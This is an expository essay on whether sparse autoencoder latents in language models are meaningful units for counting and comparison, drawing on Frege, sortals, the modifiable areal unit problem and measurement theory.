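# Is a Sparse Autoencoder Feature a Meaningful Unit for Counting and Comparison?

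## What a sparse autoencoder is and which numbers are drawn from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of another neural network from a few active entries in a large dictionary. SAEs are used mostly on large language models by researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break trained networks down into parts a person can understand. Many dictionary entries have a recognizable meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries built for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which one entry responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of neuroscience. Papers usually call such entries "features", and researchers now count them, average scores over them and use them to compare models.

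### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, the activation vector. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and most work with SAEs rests on the hypothesis that a model represents a property of the text ("this is French", "this mentions a bridge") as a direction in that space. The activation vector $x$ is then roughly a sum

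$$x \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for property $i$ and $a_i(x)$ is the strength of that property on the current input. These properties are the underlying features: what the model itself represents, whether or not anybody has found it. Nobody knows how many of them a given language model has.

Single neurons, the individual coordinates of the vector, work badly as units because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, which responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anyone counting the model's "Korean neurons" would have to decide how to count this one.

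The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number $h = a_1 - a_2$. If $h$ is 1, only the first feature is on, and if $h$ is −1, only the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, so overlap causes few errors when features are rare. For $p = 0.01$, the code fails on average once in 10,000 inputs.

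Superposition and polysemantic neurons are separate phenomena. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Neurons are just one choice of axes, so researchers searching for features have to look for directions.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

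An SAE carries out that search. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}} .$$

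Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $f(x)$ from going negative and sets most of them to zero. If $d_i$ stands for the $i$-th column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, the decoder reads

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

which, apart from the offset, has the same form as the sum over underlying features above. The hope behind the method is that the learned directions $d_i$ will coincide with the model's own directions $v_i$. Each of the $m$ entries, with its direction $d_i$ and its activation $f_i(x)$, is a latent. The number $m$ is the dictionary size, or width.

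Training minimizes a loss with two main parts over a large sample of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalizes lists in which too much is active, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. In the original design, $S$ is the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). Doubling the length of a direction $d_i$ and halving its activation would then lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every $d_i$ at unit length. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty. In both designs, the size of an activation is meaningful only relative to the length of its direction, which matters for any statistic that adds activations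 up.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to push the positive ones toward zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) scaled this design to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a threshold learned separately for each latent. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models.

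A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the input of one block and predicts that block's output. Its latents therefore describe a computation, while an SAE's describe a state. The successor collection, Gemma Scope 2, contains both SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

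The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. For the Claude dictionaries, it was below 300 per token, out of as many as 34 million latents. L0 need not grow much with the dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304, and L0 stayed between 35.2 and 43.9. Dividing L0 by dictionary size gives the average share of tokens on which a latent is active, which is about one in 22 for the smallest dictionary and one in 2,200 for the largest.

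### Latents, features and the choice of width

Much of the older literature uses "feature" both for an entry in the dictionary and for the property in the model that the entry should capture. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary entry a "latent" to keep the two apart, and the distinction matters for counting. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models SAE training as an allocation problem, in which $N$ latents are divided among the underlying features and feature $i$ receives $n_i$ of them, where $n_i$ need not be one. The model is a simplification, since it assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which real ones don't, but it illustrates how a hundred latents could represent a hundred features or only one.

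The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents. Lieberum and colleagues report this figure and say that many of the latents probably overlap. Shi and colleagues add that 30 million latents would not establish that 30 million features exist.

The researcher chooses the width $m$ before training. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the same 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents. For layer 12 of the smallest Gemma 2 model, Gemma Scope includes autoencoders of seven widths, from about 16,000 to about a million.

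In practice, the loss has not revealed the right width, as it might have by levelling off once every underlying feature had a latent. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss kept falling as they used more compute, over the whole range they tried, and that the best width for a given amount of compute kept rising with that amount. A dictionary's size can therefore reflect the compute available as much as it reflects the model. The loss is also suspect in principle. Both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, observe that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, but would explain nothing. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they advise trying several widths on the task at hand.

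### Five kinds of statistic

Researchers compute many numbers from trained SAEs. To examine what these numbers measure, we can sort them fairly well into five kinds, according to how each calculation uses the set of latents.

The simplest of these numbers is a count of latents. Researchers usually count only those that are alive, meaning that they activate at least once on a stated amount of text; the others are dead. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found about 2% of latents dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% in the one of four million and 65% in the one of 34 million. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million alive latents, all for the same layer of the same model. The count also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary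 with a different initialization and an extra loss term that revives dead latents.

Other counts include only latents that meet a condition. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) plots how many latents in each layer of two Gemma 2 models have concentrated attention weights, meaning that the ten largest sum to more than 0.95. In a count of latents "about" deception or chemistry, the condition is a verbal description.

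Averages give each latent a score and take the mean. The best-known example is the automated interpretability score. A language model looks at passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of it; a language model then uses the description to predict which of some further passages activate the latent, and the share of correct predictions is the latent's score. In the version that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, each latent gets 14 test passages, and the SAE's score is the plain mean over 100 randomly drawn latents:

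$$\mu = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{\ell} \text{Score}(\ell) .$$

A latent that is active on one token in twenty is as likely to be included in this sum as one that is active on one token in a million, and both get the same weight if included.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a mean score of 0.839 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs with different random seeds. That mean is harder to interpret than its stability suggests, because ten of the 14 test passages are random. A sparse latent is nearly always inactive on random passages, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a mean of 0.72 for dictionaries of 32,768 latents. The two means are not directly comparable, because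 the second paper tested each description on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, where always answering "inactive" would score 0.5.

The same paper gives an example of a share, a fraction with the number of latents in the denominator. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initialization. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that made the directions most similar overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, and if the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7 in both comparisons. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The share was 30% for a pair of SAEs with 131,000 latents each on the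 larger model Llama 3 8B.

Weighted totals also sum over all latents, but more active latents count for more. The weight is typically a latent's activation share, which is its fraction of the total activation across all latents and inputs, with decoder directions scaled to unit length. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compute an "effective" number of features from the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly activation is spread. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents activate at some point, but the effective number is 5,600. Most of the difference comes from latents that are active too rarely to add much to it.

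Finally, there are fixed budgets, where the researcher picks a number $k$ in advance, does something to the $k$ most relevant latents and measures the effect. Spurious correlation removal, one of the tests in *SAEBench*, uses such a budget. The experimenter trains a classifier to recognize professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so the classifier picks up both, then sets the $k$ latents most closely tied to gender to zero and records how much the classifier's accuracy on profession recovers. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with $k$ between 5 and 500 and concentrate on 20, which is few enough to inspect by hand. Twenty latents make up about 0.5% of their smallest dictionaries and about 0.002% of the million-latent dictionary they also evaluated.

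The result depends heavily on the budget. Chanin measured 0.174 for $k = 10$ and 0.351 for $k = 500$ on the same SAE. At $k = 500$, scores also fell as the SAEs received more training, when a measure of quality should rise. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this test to evaluate SAEs.

In each case, someone chose a model, a layer, a body of text and a dictionary. If a second researcher kept the same model, layer and text but trained a dictionary of a different size, which of the figures would change?

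## What counting requires of a unit

The second researcher's dictionary would have a different number of latents, as expected. That number matters only if someone takes it as the number of something in the model. Whether it can be that depends on what sort of thing has a number, a question philosophers have worked on since the nineteenth century, mostly with examples like playing cards and moons.

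### Frege's condition

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege held that a number belongs to a concept. The same men are four companies or 500 soldiers, and the same cards are one pack or 52, depending on the concept under which we count them. In section 54, he says that a finite number can belong to a concept only if the concept "isolates what falls under it in a definite manner" and "does not permit any arbitrary division of it into parts" (in the translation used in Koslicki's *Isolation and Non-Arbitrary Division*, 1997). The concept "letters in the word 'three'" meets both conditions, since it separates the t from the h, and no part of the t is itself a letter in the word. Frege concluded that no finite number belongs to the concept "red", because we can cut up a red thing in all sorts of ways and the pieces are still red.

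Things can overlap and still meet the first half of the condition. Conjoined twins who share a liver are two people. A chessboard has 64 small squares, or 204 squares if we include the larger ones they form ($1 + 4 + 9 + \dots + 64$). Both counts are correct, though the squares in the second overlap heavily. Koslicki concludes that the concept only has to determine whether each part lies inside or outside a given thing. Waves in the ocean are hard to count because the concept "wave" doesn't determine this. So the overlap between latents' directions doesn't prevent us from counting them.

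The second half is harder to state precisely. If a concept fails only when every part of a thing is of the same kind, almost no concept fails, since even water has parts (single atoms) that are not water. Koslicki therefore considers a weaker reading, on which a concept fails if we can divide things carelessly, in countless ways, and usually get more of the same. For example, a spoon dipped anywhere into a glass of water brings up water. Even this reading has exceptions. Line segments divide carelessly into line segments, yet we count them. Furniture does not divide this way, yet we count only pieces of it. Convention also matters, since English speakers count carrots but not asparagus, for no deep reason. Frege's condition is therefore a good guide but not an exact test.

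Philosophers now call a concept that supports counting a sortal. John Locke coined the word in 1690, and Peter Strawson revived it in 1959 for universals that supply a principle for distinguishing and counting particular things. Freund and Grandy (2025), in *Sortals*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warn that there is no agreed definition. Some philosophers also expect a sortal to determine what a thing essentially is, or when it ceases to exist. Counting needs much less. There are exactly two $G$s if

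$$\exists x\, \exists y\, \bigl( Gx \wedge Gy \wedge x \neq y \wedge \forall z\, (Gz \rightarrow z = x \vee z = y) \bigr),$$

that is, if there is one $G$ and another $G$, and every $G$ is one of these two. To establish this we have to recognize a $G$ and tell two of them apart. We don't have to know whether either is the one we saw last year.

Cats are easy to count, since half a cat is not a cat. Red things are harder. On one view that Freund and Grandy report, the only possible answers to "how many red things are there?" are "none" and "infinitely many", because the top half of a red thing is another red thing, and so is each third of it. Clouds are an intermediate case. A cloud can consist of smaller clouds, but on some days we can still count the clouds in the sky. Philosophers disagree about such cases. David Wiggins argued that there is no definite number of crowns on the Pope's head,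 since the Pope's crown is made of crowns, whereas Koslicki sees one crown that consists of several smaller ones.

Counties have no natural boundaries, but the law gives them boundaries, and half a county is not a county, so Iowa has exactly 99 counties. The latents of a trained SAE are countable in the same way. Its dictionary is a list of $m$ separate entries, so an SAE can have exactly 16,384 latents. There is no such list of a model's features, so anyone who counts mathematics as one feature must decide whether algebra is a second feature or part of the first.

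### Units of counting, units of measurement and useful parts

When we count Jupiter's moons, the unit is a moon. A metre is a different kind of unit, because a table two metres long does not contain two separate things called metres, and we can start measuring from either end. Switching to centimetres multiplies every length by 100, but a table that was twice as long as another remains twice as long.

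Nothing in the training of an SAE makes each latent stand for an equal amount of something, as each metre stands for an equal length. One underlying feature may receive far more latents than another. If latents were equal, a dictionary four times as large would divide everything four times as finely, and a single factor would convert results from one width to another.

Other parts are merely useful, like the pages of a road atlas. Each page helps a driver, but another publisher might cover the same country with twice as many, so the number of pages is not a fact about the country. Similarly, a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge can help a researcher find passages about the bridge, whatever else is in the dictionary, but its usefulness is not evidence of how many features the model has.

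### When the borders move

Statistics can mislead even when they use a conventional unit that supports true counts. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, Wong (2004) credits Gehlke and Biehl with discovering aspects of it in 1934 and Openshaw and Taylor with naming it in 1979. Its two forms are the scale effect, in which results change when an analyst merges or splits areas, and the zoning effect, in which results change when an analyst redraws the borders but keeps the number of areas roughly constant.

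Wong illustrates both with data from the 2000 census, which divided Washington, D.C., into tracts and the tracts into block groups. For each type of area, Wong calculated the non-white share of the population in every unit, then took the plain average of those shares.

| Division of the city | Number of units | Average non-white share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 1 | 0.6922 |
| Zip code areas | 27 | 0.5613 |
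| Census tracts | 188 | 0.7241 |
| Block groups | 433 | 0.7181 |

Nobody moved house between one row and the next. (Wong treats the zip codes as a case of the zoning effect, though they are also far fewer than the tracts, so both effects are probably at work.) The averages differ because each unit gets the same weight however many people live in it. Suppose unit $j$ has $n_j$ residents, of whom $w_j$ are non-white, and the city has $N$ residents. Weighting each unit by its population gives

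$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N} \cdot \frac{w_j}{n_j} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_j w_j ,$$

which is the share for the whole city, wherever the borders run.

Correlations have no such simple correction. The numbers of white and elderly residents correlate at 0.3247 across the tracts and 0.2800 across the block groups. Correlations tend to rise when areas are merged, because merging averages out the differences between neighbouring areas. Wong knows of no general solution. Some geographers deny that there is a problem, because different scales may reflect different processes. Others recommend repeating the analysis on several divisions and reporting the range of results. Leask and colleagues give similar advice about dictionary size. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) reports the problem beyond maps of cities, with inconsistent regression results in both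 simulated and real data.

Training a wider SAE resembles changing the scale, and retraining at the same width with a new random seed resembles redrawing the borders. The SAE case is messier because dozens of latents may be active on a single token, while every resident of Washington lives in exactly one tract. The latents of a large dictionary also need not nest inside those of a small one. Geographers can refer to the residents themselves and check any average against the figure for the whole city. The counterpart of the residents would be the network's underlying features, but it is not clear that a network has a definite population of them.

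### Which properties of canonical units matter

According to Leask and colleagues, such a population would have to be canonical, meaning unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller components). They conclude from their experiments that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, and they are unsure whether one exists.

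Counting does not need all three properties. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both lists are complete, since either is enough to describe every coloured shape, but they give different counts. With ten colours and ten shapes, the counts would be 20 and 100. A count of the model's features therefore needs uniqueness, or at least that all the eligible lists have the same length. The dimension of a space is a count of this second kind, since the axes of a plane can be chosen in infinitely many ways, none of them special, but there are always two.

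A total also requires a complete list. An incomplete list of genuine, distinct entries gives only a lower bound. However, the list only has to cover the features being counted, so someone counting a model's features for chemical elements needs a complete list of only those features.

Comparing two models also requires uniqueness, because the unit must be the same on both sides, but it doesn't require completeness. Foresters can compare the density of two forests by counting the trees on one hectare of each, as long as the two plots are equally representative. That condition matters for SAEs because if one dictionary misses a tenth of its model's features and the other misses half, a difference in the number of latents may reflect the dictionaries more than the models. Finding which features two dictionaries share also requires a rule for when a latent in one is the same as a latent in the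 other. Paulo and Belrose had to supply such a rule before they could say what fraction of latents their two SAEs had in common.

Neither counting nor comparison requires atomic units. We count cats, which consist of cells, and companies, which consist of soldiers, because Frege's condition rules out only units that can be divided arbitrarily into more of the same kind. Atomicity could still help by selecting one list of units from several. It would select the list of six latents over the list of nine, since "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". But another rule might select a list equally well, as the law does for counties. Explanation is the better reason to want atomic units, because someone who wants to know how a network handles blue squares will want to know that it handles blue and square separately.

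### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers have assumed, often without saying so, that a model has a definite list of features and that SAEs recover it imperfectly. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, breaks this view into two assumptions. The first is that a network represents everything as directions in its activation space, and the second is that each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both hold, a long enough list of features completely describes the model. Some safety proposals depend on this, such as the plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe.

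Theoretical work can also take the list of features as given. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many neurons a layer needs to represent $m$ features linearly and make them linearly readable. This mathematical question is well posed for any $m$, but applying the answer to a real model requires that the model have a definite number of features.

Researchers have found many directions with a clear meaning, which is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. Smith accepts this. The dispute is over whether networks represent everything this way.

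One of Smith's doubts is close to Frege's condition. "Dog" looks like a simple concept, but it might equally be a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have one feature for dogs and another for greyhounds, or variations on a single feature. If people can split and combine concepts at will, no list of concepts is the right one. This does not by itself rule out counting, since "dog" and "greyhound" are both good sortals and a kennel has a definite number of each. To be non-arbitrary, the division would have to rest on a fact about the network, for example that later layers use one direction as a single variable. Smith considers a version of the hypothesis along these lines more defensible, but remains sceptical of it. That version leaves open whether people can interpret the variables.

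Even a perfect list of directions may also omit some of what a model knows. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith argues that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long tree search favoured it. The program has a variable for the decision, but perhaps nothing smaller than the whole system represents the reasons. If language models hold some of their knowledge in this tacit form, the list would leave it out. The example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

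In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", and that belief in the hypothesis, once extremely widespread, had become much less so. Smith had grown more confident mainly because of a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is an argument against using features to explain understanding, but a list of variables could be definite, and therefore countable, without explaining understanding.

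If the hypothesis is right and there is a definite list of features, a sufficiently wide and well-tuned SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change in the scaling curves once the dictionary is large enough. In the discussion under the essay, Smith reported knowing of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

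## When a numerical statement is meaningful

Without such a list, a number computed from an SAE depends partly on which dictionary the researcher trained. That alone doesn't make the number useless. A temperature reading also depends on a choice, between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but meteorologists can use it because they know which statements about temperature stay true when the scale changes. The representational theory of measurement gives a general way to identify such statements. According to Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, behavioural scientists and mathematicians developed most of the theory after 1950, partly in response to physicists who had concluded that psychology could not measure anything.

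*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides the subject into two problems. The first is to justify assigning numbers to things. The second is to find out how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers.

### From rods to numbers

The theory starts without numbers. Suppose we have a set $A$ of straight rods. We can lay two rods $a$ and $b$ side by side, with their left ends level, and see whether $a$ reaches at least as far as $b$, which we write $a \succeq b$. We can also lay them end to end in a straight line to make a longer rod, $a \circ b$. The set $A$ together with $\succeq$ and $\circ$ is an empirical structure.

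To measure length is to give each rod a positive number $f(a)$ so that the numbers mirror the rods:

$$f(a) \geq f(b) \ \text{ exactly when } \ a \succeq b, \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

Mathematicians call a mapping of this kind a homomorphism. It need not be one-to-one, since two rods of the same length get the same number.

Such a mapping may not exist. A representation theorem gives conditions under which it does, and Luce and Suppes list them for length. The comparison must put all the rods in a single order, with ties allowed. The order and grouping in which we join rods must not affect the length of the result. Joining the same rod to both sides must not change a comparison, and a rod joined to its own copy must be longer than the rod alone. Enough copies of any rod, joined together, must reach as far as any other rod. Finally, whenever $a$ is longer than $b$, there must be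 a third rod so short that $a$ is still longer than $b$ and the third rod joined together. We could test several of these conditions on rods and find them false. If some rods shrank on contact with others, for example, joining the same rod to both sides might change a comparison, and then no set of numbers could mirror the rods in this way.

The proof constructs the numbers. We pick any rod $e$ as the unit and give it the number 1. To find the number for another rod $a$, we lay $n$ copies of $a$ in one row and $m$ copies of $e$ in another. If the row of $a$'s is no longer than the row of $e$'s, the length of $a$ is at most $m/n$. For example, if 5 copies of $a$ fit within 12 copies of $e$, the length of $a$ is at most 2.4. If 100 copies fit within 237, it is at most 2.37. The number $f(a)$ is the greatest lower bound of all such fractions $m/n$.

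Someone else could have picked a different unit and obtained different numbers. A uniqueness theorem establishes how different they can be. Suppose $g$ is a second mapping that satisfies both conditions, and let $\alpha = g(e)$ be the number it gives to our unit. Suppose also that for some rod $a$ the number $g(a)$ were smaller than $\alpha f(a)$. Then there would be a fraction $m/n$ with

$$\frac{g(a)}{\alpha} < \frac{m}{n} < f(a).$$

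The right-hand inequality means that $m < n f(a)$, so $m$ copies of $e$ are shorter than $n$ copies of $a$. Since $g$ must also preserve this ordering of the rods, $m\alpha < n\, g(a)$, or $m/n < g(a)/\alpha$, which contradicts the left-hand inequality. The same reasoning rules out $g(a) > \alpha f(a)$, so $g(a) = \alpha f(a)$ for every rod.

Multiplying every length by a positive constant is therefore the only change we can make, and it always preserves both conditions. Such changes, like converting metres to feet, are the admissible transformations of length. Adding 5 to every length is not admissible. It preserves the order, but the joined rod would get $f(a) + f(b) + 5$, while the numbers for its two parts would sum to $f(a) + f(b) + 10$.

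This result depends on representing joining by addition. Suppes and Zinnes point out that multiplication would work just as well. If each rod gets the number $e^{f(a)}$ (where $e$ is now the mathematical constant), the number for a joined rod is the product of the numbers for its parts, and the admissible transformations raise every number to the same positive power instead of multiplying it by a positive constant. The admissible transformations therefore depend on which numerical relations we use as well as on the rods.

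The psychologist Joel Michell rejects this account of measurement. In *Representational measurement theory*, Michell (2021) argues that we measure attributes, such as length, and not objects, such as rods, and that a system with a measurable attribute already contains real numbers. On his view, scientists estimate these numbers rather than assign them from outside, and the representational theory "refutes itself". The dispute matters less here than one might expect, because one rod is 2.37 times as long as another in both metres and feet, whether somebody assigned that ratio or discovered it. If anything, Michell's view is more demanding for a new statistic, because a count of latents could estimate something only if the model had an attribute for it to estimate.

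### Types of scale

Other procedures leave more or less freedom in assigning numbers than measuring length does. Measurement theorists classify scales by their admissible transformations, mostly using names the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different labels different | Numbers on football shirts | "These two players have different numbers" | "The striker's number is higher than the goalkeeper's" |
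| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | "Diamond is harder than quartz" | "Diamond exceeds quartz by more than gypsum exceeds talc" |
| Interval | $\alpha x + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$ | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | "It warmed up twice as much today as yesterday" | "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" |
| Ratio | $\alpha x$ with $\alpha > 0$ | Length, mass | "This rod is twice as long as that one" | "The length of this rod is 3" (no unit) |
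| Absolute | Only $x$ itself | Number of people in a room | "There are seven people in this room" | None |

The "None" in the last row follows from the definition. If the numbers cannot change, no statement about them can change from true to false, so a test that works by changing the numbers cannot detect a bad count.

### "Twice as warm as yesterday"

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it.

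Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, apply it to temperature. If yesterday's temperature was 40 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 80, then today is twice as warm as yesterday in Fahrenheit. In Celsius, the same two temperatures are 4.44 and 26.67 degrees, so today is six times as warm. The zero of each scale is a matter of convention, and moving it changes every ratio. Differences fare better. If temperatures $x$, $y$ and $z$ become $\alpha x + \beta$, $\alpha y + \beta$ and $\alpha z + \beta$, then

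$$\frac{(\alpha x + \beta) - (\alpha y + \beta)}{(\alpha y + \beta) - (\alpha z + \beta)} = \frac{x - y}{y - z},$$

so we can say that one rise was twice as large as another without naming a scale. Ratios become meaningful on the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not arbitrary, and on that scale today is only about 8% warmer than yesterday.

Naming the scale makes a numerical statement definite, but the statement still depends on the choice of scale. "Twice as warm in Fahrenheit" is true or false, but Suppes and Zinnes describe it as information about the weather relative to an arbitrary choice. If the choice were not arbitrary, they argue, some meteorological experiment could tell the Fahrenheit scale from the Celsius scale, which is absurd. In much the same way, a latent count reported with the name of its dictionary is definite but partly about the dictionary.

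The test applies to whole statements, so there is no simple list of arithmetical operations that a scale permits. Suppose the temperatures on three days are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, so that the first two add up to more than the third. If we move the zero by one degree, the temperatures become 0, 1 and 1, and the first two no longer add up to more than the third. Comparing the sum of two temperatures with a third is therefore meaningless on an interval scale. But saying that the average temperature was higher in January than in February is meaningful, although averages also involve addition, because the transformation turns each average $\bar{x}$ into $\alpha\bar{x} + \beta$, which preserves their order.

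On an ordinal scale, even comparing means is not meaningful. Suppose one group has the scores 1, 2 and 9 and another has 3, 3 and 3. The first group has the higher mean, 4 against 3. But if the scores express only an order, we could replace the 9 with a 4, and the first mean would drop to 2.33. The medians are 2 and 3 either way, so Roberts and colleagues allow comparisons of medians but not of means.

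"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and perhaps not the best one. A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example of saying that someone weighs 1,000 times as much as a year ago, which is meaningful because it is false in every unit. They also report an earlier complaint by Michell that the word encourages people to ignore "meaningless" statements that may deserve attention. The definition needs adjusting for some unusual scales, where two acceptable sets of numbers need not be related by any admissible transformation.

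A more serious doubt is whether invariance is enough to make a statement meaningful, as the "if" in "if and only if" assumes. According to Roberts and colleagues, it is widely agreed that a meaningful statement must be invariant, but much less clear that every invariant statement is meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. In classical mechanics, for example, one might also require that a statement's truth not change when we switch to a coordinate system moving at constant velocity. "The suitcase is at rest" passes the test for units, since zero metres per second is also zero miles per hour, but its truth depends on whether we measure the speed from the train or from the platform. A failed test is therefore informative, but a pass shows only that the statement's truth did not change under the transformations tested.

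### Scores for AI models

Some researchers have begun to apply these ideas to the evaluation of AI. An earlier paper on search engines, *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), sets out the representation and uniqueness theorems in order to put measures of retrieval quality on interval scales. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a general programme and classifies some familiar numbers by scale type, with leaderboard ranks as ordinal and energy consumption as ratio. Capability is harder to classify because, if one model beats another at some tasks and loses at others, "at least as capable as" may not put the models in a single order, which is the first requirement of the theorem for length.

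Even a good order supports less than people often take from it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines language models that grade responses to work tasks, and compares their grades with those of human workers. For each task $t$, take the grades $x$ with mean $\bar{x}_t$ and replace them by

$$x' = a_t x + (m_t - a_t \bar{x}_t), \qquad a_t > 0 .$$

Every ranking within the task stays the same, but the mean becomes $m_t$, which we can set to any number. For example, with $a_t = 0.5$ and $m_t = 7$, grades of 2, 4 and 6 become 6, 7 and 8. A judge that ranks the responses within each task exactly as the workers do may still be badly wrong about which tasks AI performs well. A nine-point grading scale limits how far the means can move but doesn't remove the problem. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes leaderboards for routinely treating ordinal grades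 as interval data, an error that more data cannot correct. It recommends a statistical model that does not assume equal steps between grades.

Item response theory infers ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Perrier gives a capability score from this theory as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that experts disagree about what kind of scale such scores form. Some defend an interval or even a ratio scale for test scores, while others hold that any order-preserving transformation of the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model, so only their order is meaningful.

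### Counting and the choice of objects

Suppes and Zinnes use counting as their example of an absolute scale. If seven people are in a room, choosing another unit cannot turn the number into 14, as it could with a weight. Luce and Suppes add that a count is unique "in the ideal case", and cite the 2000 presidential election in Florida as evidence that counting can be harder in practice. Open Measure's *Absolute Scale*, an entry in an online glossary, instead treats counting as a special ratio scale whose unit, the single item, is not arbitrary. Under either classification, we must already know what the items are.

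The theory makes this assumption at its first step. The derivation for length began with a set $A$ of rods, and the rest concerned mappings from $A$ into numbers. Suppes and Zinnes require only that the members of such a set be "identifiable entities", and none of the theorems specifies which entities to include.

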